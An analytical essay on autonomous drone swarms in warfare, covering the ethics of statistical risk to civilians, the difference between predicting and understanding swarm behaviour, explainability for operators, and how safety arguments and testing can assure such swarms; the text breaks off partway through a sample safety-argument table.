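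Under one proposal, autonomous weapons must meet two conditions. They must expose the other side's civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and this risk must be as low as technology allows. The analogy is a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are still better off if their overall risk of drowning falls.

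Simpson and Müller accept that a policy can be objectionable even if it minimizes expected deaths, when it endangers some people for the benefit of others. They discuss an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but they consider it objectionable because it raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection if they make civilians safer without putting any group of them in more danger.

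By the same reasoning, a swarm that halved the number of wrongful strikes could still be unacceptable if the remaining strikes fell on one village and put its people in more danger than before. Even this defence of statistical justification therefore depends on how the risk is distributed, which a forecast of the total cannot show.

Showing that a swarm meets the standard is also hard. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of exactly one wrongful strike in 1,000 flights is 37%. If the rate is twice as high, the chance is still 27%. One death in ten missions is therefore very weak evidence of which rate is correct, and many more people might die before there is enough combat data to tell.

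Wood's position also allows a commander to justify an attack before launch, but only for a particular use. One example is a fully autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a narrow area and time. If the site is purely military, he thinks a person may not need to make further judgements during the attack. He also points out that weapons can do the wrong thing predictably. Anti-radiation missiles generally attack the strongest radio source they detect, even if it is civilian. In his view, the fault then lies with someone who negligently used them near civilian transmitters. This argument is convincing when users know about the limitation, but it is less useful for a flaw that nobody has discovered.

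Francis and Karhu argue that it can matter morally whether anyone knows who the victims will be. They imagine three unconscious patients, two of whom will die without treatment. A drug would save those two but kill the third. While nobody knows which patient that is, the drug lowers each patient's chance of death from two thirds to one third. Once the doctors know, giving the drug means killing an identified patient to save two others. Francis and Karhu think it can be right to program a robot in advance to give the drug, even though it would be wrong for a doctor to give it later.

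The philosopher Johann Frick proposed a test that would rule this out. Each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to every person at the time it happens, even if a programmed machine carries it out. Frick imagines a machine that chooses ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery and kills them in experiments that cure the other 90. Before the lottery, each child has a 90% chance of a cure. Frick still thinks it would be wrong to start the machine, because nobody could justify the killings to the ten children once it had chosen them. By similar reasoning, the commander would have to justify the strike to the farmer, and the farmer's earlier low risk would not be enough.

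Francis and Karhu reply that a machine is not a moral agent, so only the human decisions to program and start it need justification. They also change the example so that pressing a button immediately kills ten random children, whose bodies then provide the cure. In this version, no machine selects a child and later kills it, but pressing the button seems just as wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that Frick's test explains what is wrong with the experiment. However, their argument for the medical robot depends on every patient benefiting from the gamble. The farmer benefits only if the swarm meets Simpson and Müller's requirement that it replace something more dangerous.

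Steuwer asks whether a low risk is a matter of chance or merely reflects ignorance. In one case he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster by releasing a dust that will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, a person with an unidentified genetic condition. Each named Californian seems to face a risk of 1 in 40 million, but the person with the condition is certain to die. Steuwer thinks this person can object to being condemned to death, even though nobody knows who it is.

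In another case, a giant roulette wheel selects the victim by pure chance. Steuwer thinks each person can then object only to a risk of 1 in 40 million. Otsuka disagrees and would treat the wheel like the dust, because one person will certainly die either way. In a further case, 40 million guns each have an independent 1 in 40 million chance of killing the person they point at. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten missions, with one expected death and a 63% chance of at least one.

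Independent drone errors caused by gusts of wind are like the example of the guns. The vehicle with the pipe on its roof is more like the example of the dust, because the software will make nearly any drone that meets the vehicle strike it. On Steuwer's view, the vehicle's owner may therefore have a much stronger complaint than one would expect from the average of 1 in 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because chance may still determine whether a drone ever meets the vehicle.

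Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, distinguishes a risk to someone who certainly exists from an equal chance that there is someone to kill. Suppose you must either aim a revolver with a round in one of its six chambers at someone and pull the trigger once, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The chance of a death is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. If the box is empty, you owe nobody a justification, whereas the person facing the revolver certainly exists. A commander who accepted this argument would rather attack a shed that might contain a civilian than take an equal risk with a civilian in plain view. You could not tell from the expected number of deaths which of these the swarm was doing.

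Other critics would object to the strike even if the swarm had an excellent record. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that systematic killing puts people into fixed categories and suppresses individual differences that may determine whether it is just to attack them. They also cite Christof Heyns, who objected that the target of an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. However, this objection also applies to long-range missiles, whose targets usually cannot make such an appeal.

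Sparrow (2016) concedes in *Robots and Respect* that if autonomous weapons are only the means by which people kill, what respect requires is "essentially conventional". He still thinks the argument from respect is strong enough to support a ban. Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change as robots become familiar, which would make the argument much weaker.

Some positions fall between the two sides. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is worse when the act carried a higher risk of doing so, because it shows greater disrespect and undermines the victim's security more seriously. On this view, the low risk makes killing the farmer a less serious wrong, but the killing still violates the farmer's rights. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* similarly proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Applying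 either view to the farmer requires knowing how much danger the farmer was in before the launch, and that danger could be far from the swarm's average of 1 in 1,000.

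## The difference between predicting a swarm and understanding it

It is possible to predict how often a swarm will go wrong without understanding why. With a long enough record of past missions, a planner could forecast how often the drones will wrongly strike civilian vehicles, but might never learn that the vehicles in danger are those with a pipe on the roof. An engineer who knew which features the software uses to identify a gun would understand why, and might have guessed that these vehicles were at risk before the first mission.

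Understandability is how well a given person can understand why a system does what it does. Holland Michel pairs it with predictability, saying that an AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Spazian and colleagues stress that understandability depends on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the environment, as well as on the system itself. A swarm may therefore make sense to its designer but not to a tired operator with two days of training.

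In 2003, US Army Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training for such a complex supervisory job. An investigator with a week to study the same data could have understood much more. UNIDIR also distinguishes between displays that help people understand a system while it acts and explanations of what it did earlier. The displays are probably more useful in combat, but explanations can improve operators' understanding of how the system works before the next mission.

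### Good forecasts that nobody can explain

Suppose engineers train a neural network to control all 100 drones. Over 200 trial missions, the swarm completes 70 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Nobody can explain why drone 37 skipped one plot and searched the next, because the decision depended on millions of numbers in the network. The planner can still forecast the next mission under the same conditions as accurately as if a programmer had written every rule by hand.

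*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives a similar, real example. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat competition, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects, although some of their decisions were almost certainly opaque.

Wood also compares opaque AI to a combat dog. A handler cannot read the dog's mind but usually knows what it will do. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting the handler's dog. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and knows which ones mean he should reach for the leash. He doubts that a written description would help a stranger much, because the stranger would not know how Buddy normally sniffs.

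### Simple rules with a surprising result

The opposite can also happen. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, study a group of robots that each have a light and a clock. The rules are short:

- Each clock rises steadily from 0 to a threshold f.
- When a robot's clock reaches f, the robot flashes and its clock returns to 0.
- Whenever a robot flashes, every other robot multiplies its own clock reading by a fixed number α, which is greater than 1. If the result is f or more, that clock returns to 0 as well.

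The robots end up flashing together, although no rule requires it. For example, suppose two robots with f = 10 seconds and α = 1.2 start half a cycle apart, so the first flashes when the second's clock reads 5. The second clock jumps to 6, and the second robot flashes 4 seconds later. The first clock then jumps from 4 to 4.8, and the first robot flashes after another 5.2 seconds. The next gaps between flashes are about 3.8, 5.5, 3.4 and 5.9 seconds. The gaps grow more uneven until, 57 seconds after the first flash, one robot flashes while the other's clock reads 8.6. Multiplying 8.6 by 1.2 gives more than 10, so both clocks return to 0 at the same moment and the robots flash in unison from then on.

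Some algebra shows that this was no accident. If x is the reading of the other robot's clock at one flash, the corresponding reading at the next flash is

x′ = f − αx

The robots could alternate evenly forever only if x were exactly f/(1 + α), which is about 4.55 here. Each flash multiplies any difference from that value by −α. Because α is greater than 1, the difference grows until the clocks coincide. If α were 0.9, so that each flash set the other clock back slightly, the difference would shrink and the robots would settle into taking turns. Someone could know all the rules and still not notice that changing α from 1.1 to 0.9 reverses the group's behavior.

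With 100 robots, each flash changes up to 99 other clocks, and working out the consequences by hand is hopeless. Schupp and colleagues observe that an individual robot is easy to understand, but the behaviour of the whole swarm is difficult to predict. An engineer may understand drone 37 completely without understanding the swarm, so we need to specify what a person understands, just as we need to specify what they predict.

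### What understanding adds to a good record

Wood points out that nobody can know exactly what a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel either. He thinks we should instead ask whether we can predict what a drone will do given various inputs. We can answer this from a record of past missions if the inputs have occurred before. For new inputs, somebody needs at least a rough idea of how the system works.

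Suppose the 100 drones have averaged 70 successes per mission over fifty missions, all in sunshine, and tomorrow will be overcast. The record contains no evidence about overcast days. If engineers know that the drones find vehicles mainly by their shadows, they can warn the planner to expect far fewer successes. If the drones look for warm engines instead, clouds should matter little, but the drones may miss vehicles that have been parked overnight. Both designs could have produced the same fifty results, so the planner needs to know something about how the drones work to judge whether the forecast of 70 still applies. The engineers could be wrong about how the drones work, and a trial on one overcast day would be an easy way to check.

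Understanding can also help people notice that conditions have changed. Suppose an enemy begins jamming the northern edge of the area, and the 20 drones there now have a 0.35 chance of success instead of 0.7. The expected total falls from 70 to 63. A planner who watches only the total would have little reason to worry, because about 8% of ordinary missions end with 63 successes or fewer. The change is much easier to see in the results of the northern drones, which normally average 14 successes and have only about a 1 in 800 chance of 7 or fewer.

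However, the planner has to know to look there. Anyone who sorts the drones in hundreds of ways, such as by age, battery or height, will probably find some group that did very badly by chance. An engineer who knows that the drones depend on a radio relay in the south would check the northern drones first, since they are farthest from it.

An explanation is most clearly needed after a failure. If the swarm completes only 30 tasks, the planner knows that something went wrong, but not whether to wait for better weather, replace the software or look for a jammer. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) shows how many explanations an apparent failure can have. It reports a questionnaire given to 26 swarm experts about a drone swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search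 area. One expert thought the drones were charging their batteries as planned, another that they were waiting for slower members, and a third that they had not stopped but were avoiding obstacles. An operator who accepted the wrong explanation might abandon a mission that was going well.

In the other scenario, the swarm missed a casualty. Across both scenarios, the experts' explanations most often involved disagreement among the agents (24 times), followed by path planning (22), communication (19), hardware (16), task allocation (14) and the system's basic design (5). Because the failures were invented, these counts show which causes the experts thought of, not how often each one makes swarms fail. But the list is a useful warning about what a display showing only the swarm's position would leave out.

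Finding the cause also matters for assigning responsibility. Spazian and colleagues note that a review after an attack has to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. Good average performance on earlier missions would not be enough to answer either question.

### What people can foresee by watching

An operator watching a swarm on a screen forecasts its movement by eye. *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues, 2023), a study from Tufts University and the US Army, tested how well people do this. Twenty-four participants watched a group of triangles move across a screen in a straight line, an arc or a wave. The triangles either moved in lockstep or followed a leader. When the group disappeared from view, participants clicked the mouse to estimate where it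 would be and when.

The participants underestimated time, and they were less accurate about position when the path was complex. It made little difference whether the triangles moved in lockstep or followed a leader. Eye tracking showed, perhaps unexpectedly, that participants' eyes followed the arc more closely than the wave or the straight line. Alzihabi and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures how well people perceive a swarm.

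Earlier research helps explain why people might predict the group better than its members. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's summary of the study, people can follow only about three to five moving objects at once. They tend to perceive larger groups as a whole and can quickly judge average properties such as size, motion and central position. However, *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that a swarm's apparent heading biases people's estimates of its centre, even when the swarm is standing still.

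This evidence comes from people following shapes for a short time on a quiet screen. The triangles had no targets and were not under fire, and participants could correctly guess the group's next position without knowing why it was going there. People may also be able to recognise a pattern without being able to describe how it arises. *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (Harvey, Merrick and Abbass, 2018) reports that observers immediately recognised a natural flock in Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer model of flocking, although its dynamics were hard to quantify.

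### Whether to show the drones or a summary

Showing an operator 100 moving dots may help little if people can follow only a handful of objects. *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) compared four displays. One showed every robot, one showed only the swarm's average position with an ellipse around it, and two showed a few leaders. Participants watched swarms perform three kinds of behaviour and predicted their future states. They were as accurate with the average and ellipse as with every robot shown, and less accurate with the leaders.

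This is a good argument for a summary when the operator needs to know where the whole swarm is going, but a weaker one when the operator has to notice something unusual. If one of 100 drones strays five kilometres from the rest, the average position moves by only 50 metres. If the swarm splits equally between two valleys, the average may lie on the ridge between them, where there are no drones. An ellipse drawn around all the drones would stretch in both cases, but the operator could not tell from its outline whether one drone had left or fifty.

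A sensible display might therefore show the summary by default and add a warning when a drone approaches the boundary or the swarm divides. Designers have to choose those warnings before the mission, so they need to understand how the swarm is likely to go wrong. The best summary also depends on the task. Naiseh and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 100 participants chose between a heat map of the swarm's coverage and individual points, and their preferences varied by task.

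Explanations raise a similar problem. One expert in the questionnaire warned that explaining a swarm of 100 could be extremely demanding, and another wanted tools to summarise the swarm's decision. Many of the experts' questions were already about the group, such as how many robots had detected a casualty or what share of them agreed. Naiseh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mualla and others that compared no explanations, detailed explanations from every agent, and a filtered selection. Participants preferred the filtered explanations, which also increased their trust in the swarm and their understanding of it. But more trust is an improvement only if the swarm is trustworthy, and a filter could remove a message that would have revealed a fault.

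Explanations can also be out of date. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its last report is 30 seconds old, it could be 600 metres from where the display shows it. One expert thought it might be better to hide such information from operators. That seems risky unless the display marks which drones have stopped reporting, because several drones stopping at once may be the first sign of jamming.

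### Do the people who use a swarm need explanations?

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of military AI. Wood accepts that it is valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes, but thinks it matters much less to the people who deploy it.

His argument depends on when someone could use an explanation. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Before the mission, nobody knows exactly what it will encounter, so a list of everything that might affect its decisions would be either incomplete or too long to use. If a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the detail that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat.

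Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an AI system analyzed a picture of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the picture supported the label "Siberian husky", and another showed which parts supported "transverse flute". The maps looked almost the same. An operator who saw only one might have found it convincing with either label.

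Wood also worries that armed forces with explainable systems might assume that anyone with general training could operate any of them, or might treat explainability as a formality. He would prefer dedicated handlers who train with a particular system and learn when not to rely on it. He cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and thinks explanations of how the ship's combat system worked would not have prevented it.

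Other writers disagree, though mostly without answering Wood directly. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues that commanders need explainability because the legality of an action in war often depends on whether the explanation given for it is true. A commander could truthfully justify a launch by citing the swarm's record in similar conditions. But to judge whether conditions are similar, the commander needs some idea of what the swarm responds to, as the example of the overcast day shows.

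Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues that people who do not sufficiently understand a system will lose the ability to predict it. This is too strong in general, since a handler can predict a dog without understanding its mind, but it is persuasive for conditions outside the handler's experience. The group's paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal requirement that would prohibit some ways of operating and make it easier to assign responsibility after harm. Wood's argument does little to undermine this proposal, because investigators can read an explanation after the battle even if operators had no time to read it.

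Engineers may not be able to supply good explanations. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) reports that some scholars think much of the research on explaining AI systems offers only an "ersatz understanding", because it explains a simpler model that approximates the real one. She also asks whether a commander needs to understand how every part of an AI system is connected, and says there is active debate about how much understanding is necessary.

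Wood is probably right that an operator does not need to follow each drone's calculations. Engineers could turn their understanding into a short instruction, such as "do not use under cloud", which a commander can follow without knowing about shadows. His case is weaker during the mission. If the jammer appears at minute 20, an engineer who finds the cause the next day is too late, so somebody on duty needs to know which signs to look for.

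The comparison with a dog also fits a swarm less well than it fits a single machine. A handler can't get to know an individual drone over several years if it destroys itself on its first mission. The handler could become familiar with the swarm as a whole, as long as the replacement drones are identical and run the same software. After an update, the swarm may look the same but behave differently, and the handler's experience could then be misleading. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) predicts that people will find it increasingly difficult to maintain an accurate picture of AI systems as the systems learn and change.

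Familiarity is also little help with rare errors, because a handler could easily watch ten missions without seeing a single wrongful strike.

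## What a safety argument for a swarm has to predict

A swarm's designers have to convince others, such as a regulator or a commander, that the swarm is safe enough to use. They usually do this with a safety argument, also called a safety case or an assurance case. According to *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence laboratory, such an argument organises evidence about a system and its development into a logical structure.

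A safety argument has a claim at the top, such as "these 100 drones can attack vehicles in this area for an hour with an acceptable risk to civilians". Sub-claims support it, evidence supports the sub-claims, and the argument lists its assumptions. One sub-claim might be that the drones stay inside the area, with flight tests as evidence and working satellite navigation as an assumption. If the enemy jams satellite signals, anyone can see which sub-claims have lost their support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim also specify the software version, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk, and that the argument show which assumptions are shared by several pieces of evidence.

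### Three forms of claim

Like the questions people ask about the 100 drones, most claims about how a swarm will behave are forecasts of a total ("at least 60 drones succeed in 95% of missions"), bounds on every agent ("no drone ever strikes outside the area") or forecasts of one agent ("drone 37 will be over the bridge at minute 20").

A forecast of a total and a bound on each drone need different evidence. The forecast depends on how often the drones err together, so engineers have to test the whole swarm. They can test the bound mostly on single drones. Suppose each drone has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of breaking the bound during an hour. The chance that any of 100 drones breaks it in that hour is then at most 1 in 100,000, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the drones tend to fail together. Engineers still have to show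 that a drone keeps to the bound as reliably among 99 others as it does alone.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce bounds without predicting what the swarm's software will do. Each drone carries a safety monitor, a separate piece of hardware that can overrule the software. The monitor slows the drone down if a motor does not turn at the commanded speed, lands it if its satellite position becomes too uncertain, and sends it home if it loses radio contact.

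They assume that a flight computer fails about once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails undetected once in 100 million. If C is the share of computer faults that the monitor catches, the rate of uncontrolled crashes per hour is roughly

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸

To keep this below 1 in 10 million, C must be more than 99.91%. This is a design on paper, and the failure rates are assumptions or targets. But it shows how a swarm could stay within a known limit even when its behavior can't be predicted.

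A monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can compare a drone's position with a map and the time with a clock, but no instrument measures whether the people in a truck are civilians. To judge this, a monitor would need the same kind of image recognition as the software it was checking, and it might make the same mistakes. Inside the permitted area, engineers can therefore usually support only a forecast of how many wrongful strikes there will be, not a bound such as "No drone ever makes a wrongful strike."

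### Which hazards need which form

Giacomossi and colleagues set a different target for each hazard of a search-and-rescue swarm. They would accept a failure to find the missing person up to once in 1,000 hours, an uncontrolled crash of one drone once in 10 million, and a collision involving several drones once in a billion. Whether the swarm finds the person is a result of the whole search, so it calls for a forecast of a total, while the limits on crashes call for bounds. The attack by 100 drones has a similar mixture of hazards:

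| Hazard | What the argument has to predict | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The attack falls short and leaves friendly troops exposed | How many drones succeed | Total |
| A drone strikes outside the area or after the hour | That no drone can do so | Bound |
| A drone makes a wrongful strike inside the area | How likely a mission is to include one or more | Total |
| Too many drones crowd into one street | The largest number there at once | Total |
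| A drone hits an aircraft outside the area | That no drone leaves | Bound |
| Two drones hit each other | Where each could be in the next few seconds | One agent |

Civil rules also rely heavily on bounds. *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*, an article in the magazine Drones, says that operators of higher-risk flights must show that the consequences of a loss of control stay inside an approved volume. Under *CAP 722E* (2022), the UK's Civil Aviation Authority no longer requires operators of some swarms to state the dimensions and location of this volume in their safety case. They instead explain how they will calculate it for each operation. Ground robots need bounds too. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), a group that discussed railway robots wanted the safety argument to address the danger of a robot straying into operational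 areas.

This supports the idea that safety arguments need many forecasts of totals and many bounds, but few forecasts of individual agents. Airspace that drones share with crewed aircraft is a counterexample. If a medical helicopter has to cross the search area, its pilot needs to know where individual drones will be, and knowing that they are all somewhere inside the area doesn't help.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes a method that could help, although the paper tests it only on drones. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and the error in its satellite position. It sends this box to the others. When a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. In outdoor tests, the team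 ordered eight drones to fly to the same point at the same height, and none collided.

This is a forecast of one agent, but it covers only four seconds and gives only a small box that moves with the drone. Nobody has to know where drone 37 will be at minute 20, or even where in its box it will be two seconds from now.

The tests also show how fragile such forecasts can be. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. A drone sends about eight boxes in four seconds, so if each had an independent 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all eight would be less than 1 in 1,000. But a jammer could block them all, and some of the messages that arrived took more than two seconds. A helicopter would also need to send its own box or detect the drones itself, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air.

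Other cases need a longer forecast of one agent. If only drone 37 carries the radio relay, the argument must cover where it will be and how likely it is to fail, because no other drone can replace it. Drones that all return to base at once might also collide. Giacomossi and colleagues deal with this by setting each drone's height by its identification number. Designers can often do the same elsewhere by making one part of each drone's mission predictable and leaving the rest open.

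### AERoS, a method for emergent behaviour

Existing robot standards mostly cover the safety of individual robots. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method for assuring machine learning to behaviour that emerges from a whole swarm. Its example is a cloakroom where robots collect, store and return jackets at an event with 50 to 10,000 guests.

The method has six stages. Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem.

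| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | In the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the surroundings, the robots and the behaviour expected of the swarm | Safety requirements for the swarm | Robots must not block important routes |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements from stage 1 | Measurable limits, checked by review and simulation | Fewer than one high-impact collision a day |
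| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Rules for data and tests; measures of success | A box counts as delivered only if all four feet are in the zone |
| 4. Behaviour | The limits, test surroundings and measures of success | A tested algorithm and a record of design decisions | A cap on each robot's speed may reduce collisions |
| 5. Verification | The limits, the algorithm and test scenarios | A log of which limits the swarm meets | So many boxes that they form an obstacle |
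| 6. Deployment | The verified algorithm and the descriptions from stage 1 | A list of expected gaps between tests and reality; results from the real system | A trial in a separate storage area, with a way to shut down every robot |

At each stage, the developers also fill in a template that connects the new evidence to a safety claim. The six completed templates make up the safety case.

Stage 2 sets some requirements for each robot and others for the swarm as a whole. Each robot must weigh less than 3 kilograms and stay below 0.25 metres per second when a guest is within three metres. An engineer can test these limits on one robot. But the robots must also come within two metres of a person fewer than ten times in total over 1,000 seconds. No robot can ensure this alone, because the total depends on what the others do and where people walk.

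Some limits cover normal operation and others cover faults. One fault limit requires that high-impact collisions rise by less than 0.1% if a tenth of the robots lose all communication. This would be very hard to check, because if the normal rate is below one collision a day, a 0.1% increase is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. Abeywickrama and colleagues offer these limits as examples and had not yet worked through the whole process for one swarm.

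Stage 4 contains the hardest step, because the requirement applies to the swarm but a programmer can write rules only for individual robots. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an open research problem. Engineers can specify a single robot's properties conventionally, but they lack good methods for specifying swarm-level properties in a form they can use to develop, verify and monitor the swarm.

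It may not be obvious whether to give a goal to each drone or to the swarm. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, gives the example of drones mapping a large area. If each drone maps only its own segment, losing one leaves a hole in the map, so it makes sense to treat the drones as individuals with separate goals. If the others take over the missing segment, it makes more sense to treat the swarm as one agent with one goal. Such a swarm could lose drone 37, still map the whole area, and yet violate a requirement that "drone 37 shall map segment 37".

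### A requirement that the robots broke

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom example with five robots and three loads in an arena 3.7 metres square. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one at a time was allowed in an amber zone around it. The red-zone rule limits each robot individually, while the amber-zone rule limits the total number of robots in the zone, so a robot that enters breaks the rule only if another is already there.

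The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a more realistic one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. The robots broke the fire-exit requirement in both simulators and in reality. Tape marked the zones on the floor but had no effect on the robots, which wandered at random until they found something to carry. The team suggests placing a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it, so that meeting the requirement would depend on a rule each robot can follow rather than on emergent behaviour.

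The simulators correctly predicted that the swarm would break the rules, but not how badly. At least one robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds per trial in the realistic simulator and 73 seconds in the physical trials. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 11 seconds in the simulator and 44 seconds in the physical trials. Some of this difference may be chance, because there were only five physical trials, and the team judged that running enough trials to find out would cost too much.

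### What fifty clean missions show

Suppose the 100 drones fly fifty trial missions without a wrongful strike. Let p be the chance that a mission includes at least one wrongful strike. If the missions are independent, the chance of fifty missions without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 5% when p is about 5.8%, and lower for any higher p. The engineers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of missions will include a wrongful strike.

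The same trials include 5,000 flights by individual drones. These can be counted separately only if the drones on each mission err independently. In that case, putting 5,000 into the formula instead of 50 gives an upper limit of 0.06% per drone per mission. If the sole danger is a software fault that affects all the drones at once, it had only 50 chances to appear in the trials, and the chance that any given drone makes a wrongful strike on its next mission could be as high as 6%.

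For another mission with 100 drones, the choice between these assumptions makes no difference, since both give a limit of about 6%. It matters when somebody applies the result to a swarm of another size:

| Drones on the next mission | Limit on the chance of a bad mission if drones err independently | Limit if the only danger is a fault they all share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 100 | 6% | 6% |
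| 1,000 | 45% | 6% |

A commander who sends ten drones and assumes their failures are independent could be ten times too optimistic. For 1,000 drones, assuming a shared fault gives the lower figure, but relying on that figure would be unwise because 1,000 drones may interact in ways that 100 never did.

Showing that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 will include a wrongful strike takes about 3,000 missions without one, or more than eight years of testing at one mission a day. If one wrongful strike occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4,700 missions. A swarm that meets the standard could easily fail such a test. If its true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 missions without a wrongful strike.

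By comparison, if at least 60 drones succeed in each of 59 missions, that is enough to show that at least 60 succeed in 95% of missions. Showing that a swarm is effective can therefore take far fewer trials than showing that it is safe.

Even fifty outdoor missions would be unusual. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms, and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. Simulated missions cost less, but engineers can't just add them to the count of real ones. If the simulator's tractors look less like tanks than real tractors do, 3,000 simulated missions could all be free of errors because of that one difference. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering this kind of dependence between results. *Formal Specification and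 Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) concludes that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, and recommends mathematical proofs about their software as well.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a safeguard instead of waiting for accidents. Showing by flight alone that a drone crashes less than once in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without a crash. But if Giacomossi and colleagues' assumed failure rates are right, the monitor only has to catch 99.91% of computer faults to meet that target. Engineers could show this with 95% confidence by creating about 3,300 faults on a test bench, provided the monitor caught them all and the faults were representative of those that occur in flight.

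### Should regulators accept a graded risk?

Civil aviation already grades the risk of drone flights. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), a method from an international group of aviation regulators, sorts operations into six levels and recommends safety objectives for each. Blanchard and colleagues propose a graded approach for autonomous weapons, partly in response to the ICRC's recommendation to rule out unpredictable ones. That recommendation would require states to agree on how much unpredictability is too much. Grading would also let states weigh the dangers of these weapons against possible benefits, such as better compliance with the laws of war.

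The method borrows four factors from research on climate risk. For a swarm, the hazard might be faulty target recognition, and exposure would depend on who is in the area. Vulnerability would depend partly on whether those people can leave, and the response would include geofences and the ability to recall the drones. Assessors use these factors to judge how severe and how likely the harm would be, and a matrix converts the two judgements into a rating of negligible, low, high or extreme. States and other interested parties would decide together how much risk to tolerate, weighing the military benefit against the threat to principles such as the protection of civilians.

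The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. Blanchard and colleagues concede that likelihoods in such matrices are partly subjective, so two regulators could rate the same weapon differently. They also decline to put numbers on the legal and ethical principles, because there is no consensus and the numbers might seem arbitrary. As a partial remedy, they would raise the rating when the knowledge behind it is weak. An unlikely event that assessors understand poorly would then get the same rating as a likelier one they understand well.

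The rating for the 100 drones depends on these choices. In Blanchard and colleagues' illustrative matrix, a "serious" harm is rated negligible if its likelihood is below 20%, high between 20% and 60%, and extreme above that. If each drone has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful strike on each mission, the chance of at least one such strike is 9.5% for one mission, which is rated negligible. If that estimate comes only from simulation, the adjustment for weak knowledge could raise the rating to high. Over ten missions, the chance is 63%, which is rated extreme. A real regulator would presumably use much finer bands, but would still have to specify whether the likelihood applies to a drone, a mission or a whole campaign.

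Graded risk is still a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand. The objection is strongest when an estimate is low only because nobody has seen a failure yet. After fifty missions without a failure, a regulator should use the upper limit of 6% rather than the observed rate of zero.

### A safety argument for the 100 drones

Suppose the top claim is that these 100 drones, running the software version used in the trials, can attack vehicles in the marked area for one hour in clear weather with acceptable risk. A short argument might look like this:

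| Sub-claim | Form | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 drones succeed in 95% of missions | Total | Fifty trials, with an average of 70 successes and a standard deviation of 4.6 | The enemy does not jam the drones |
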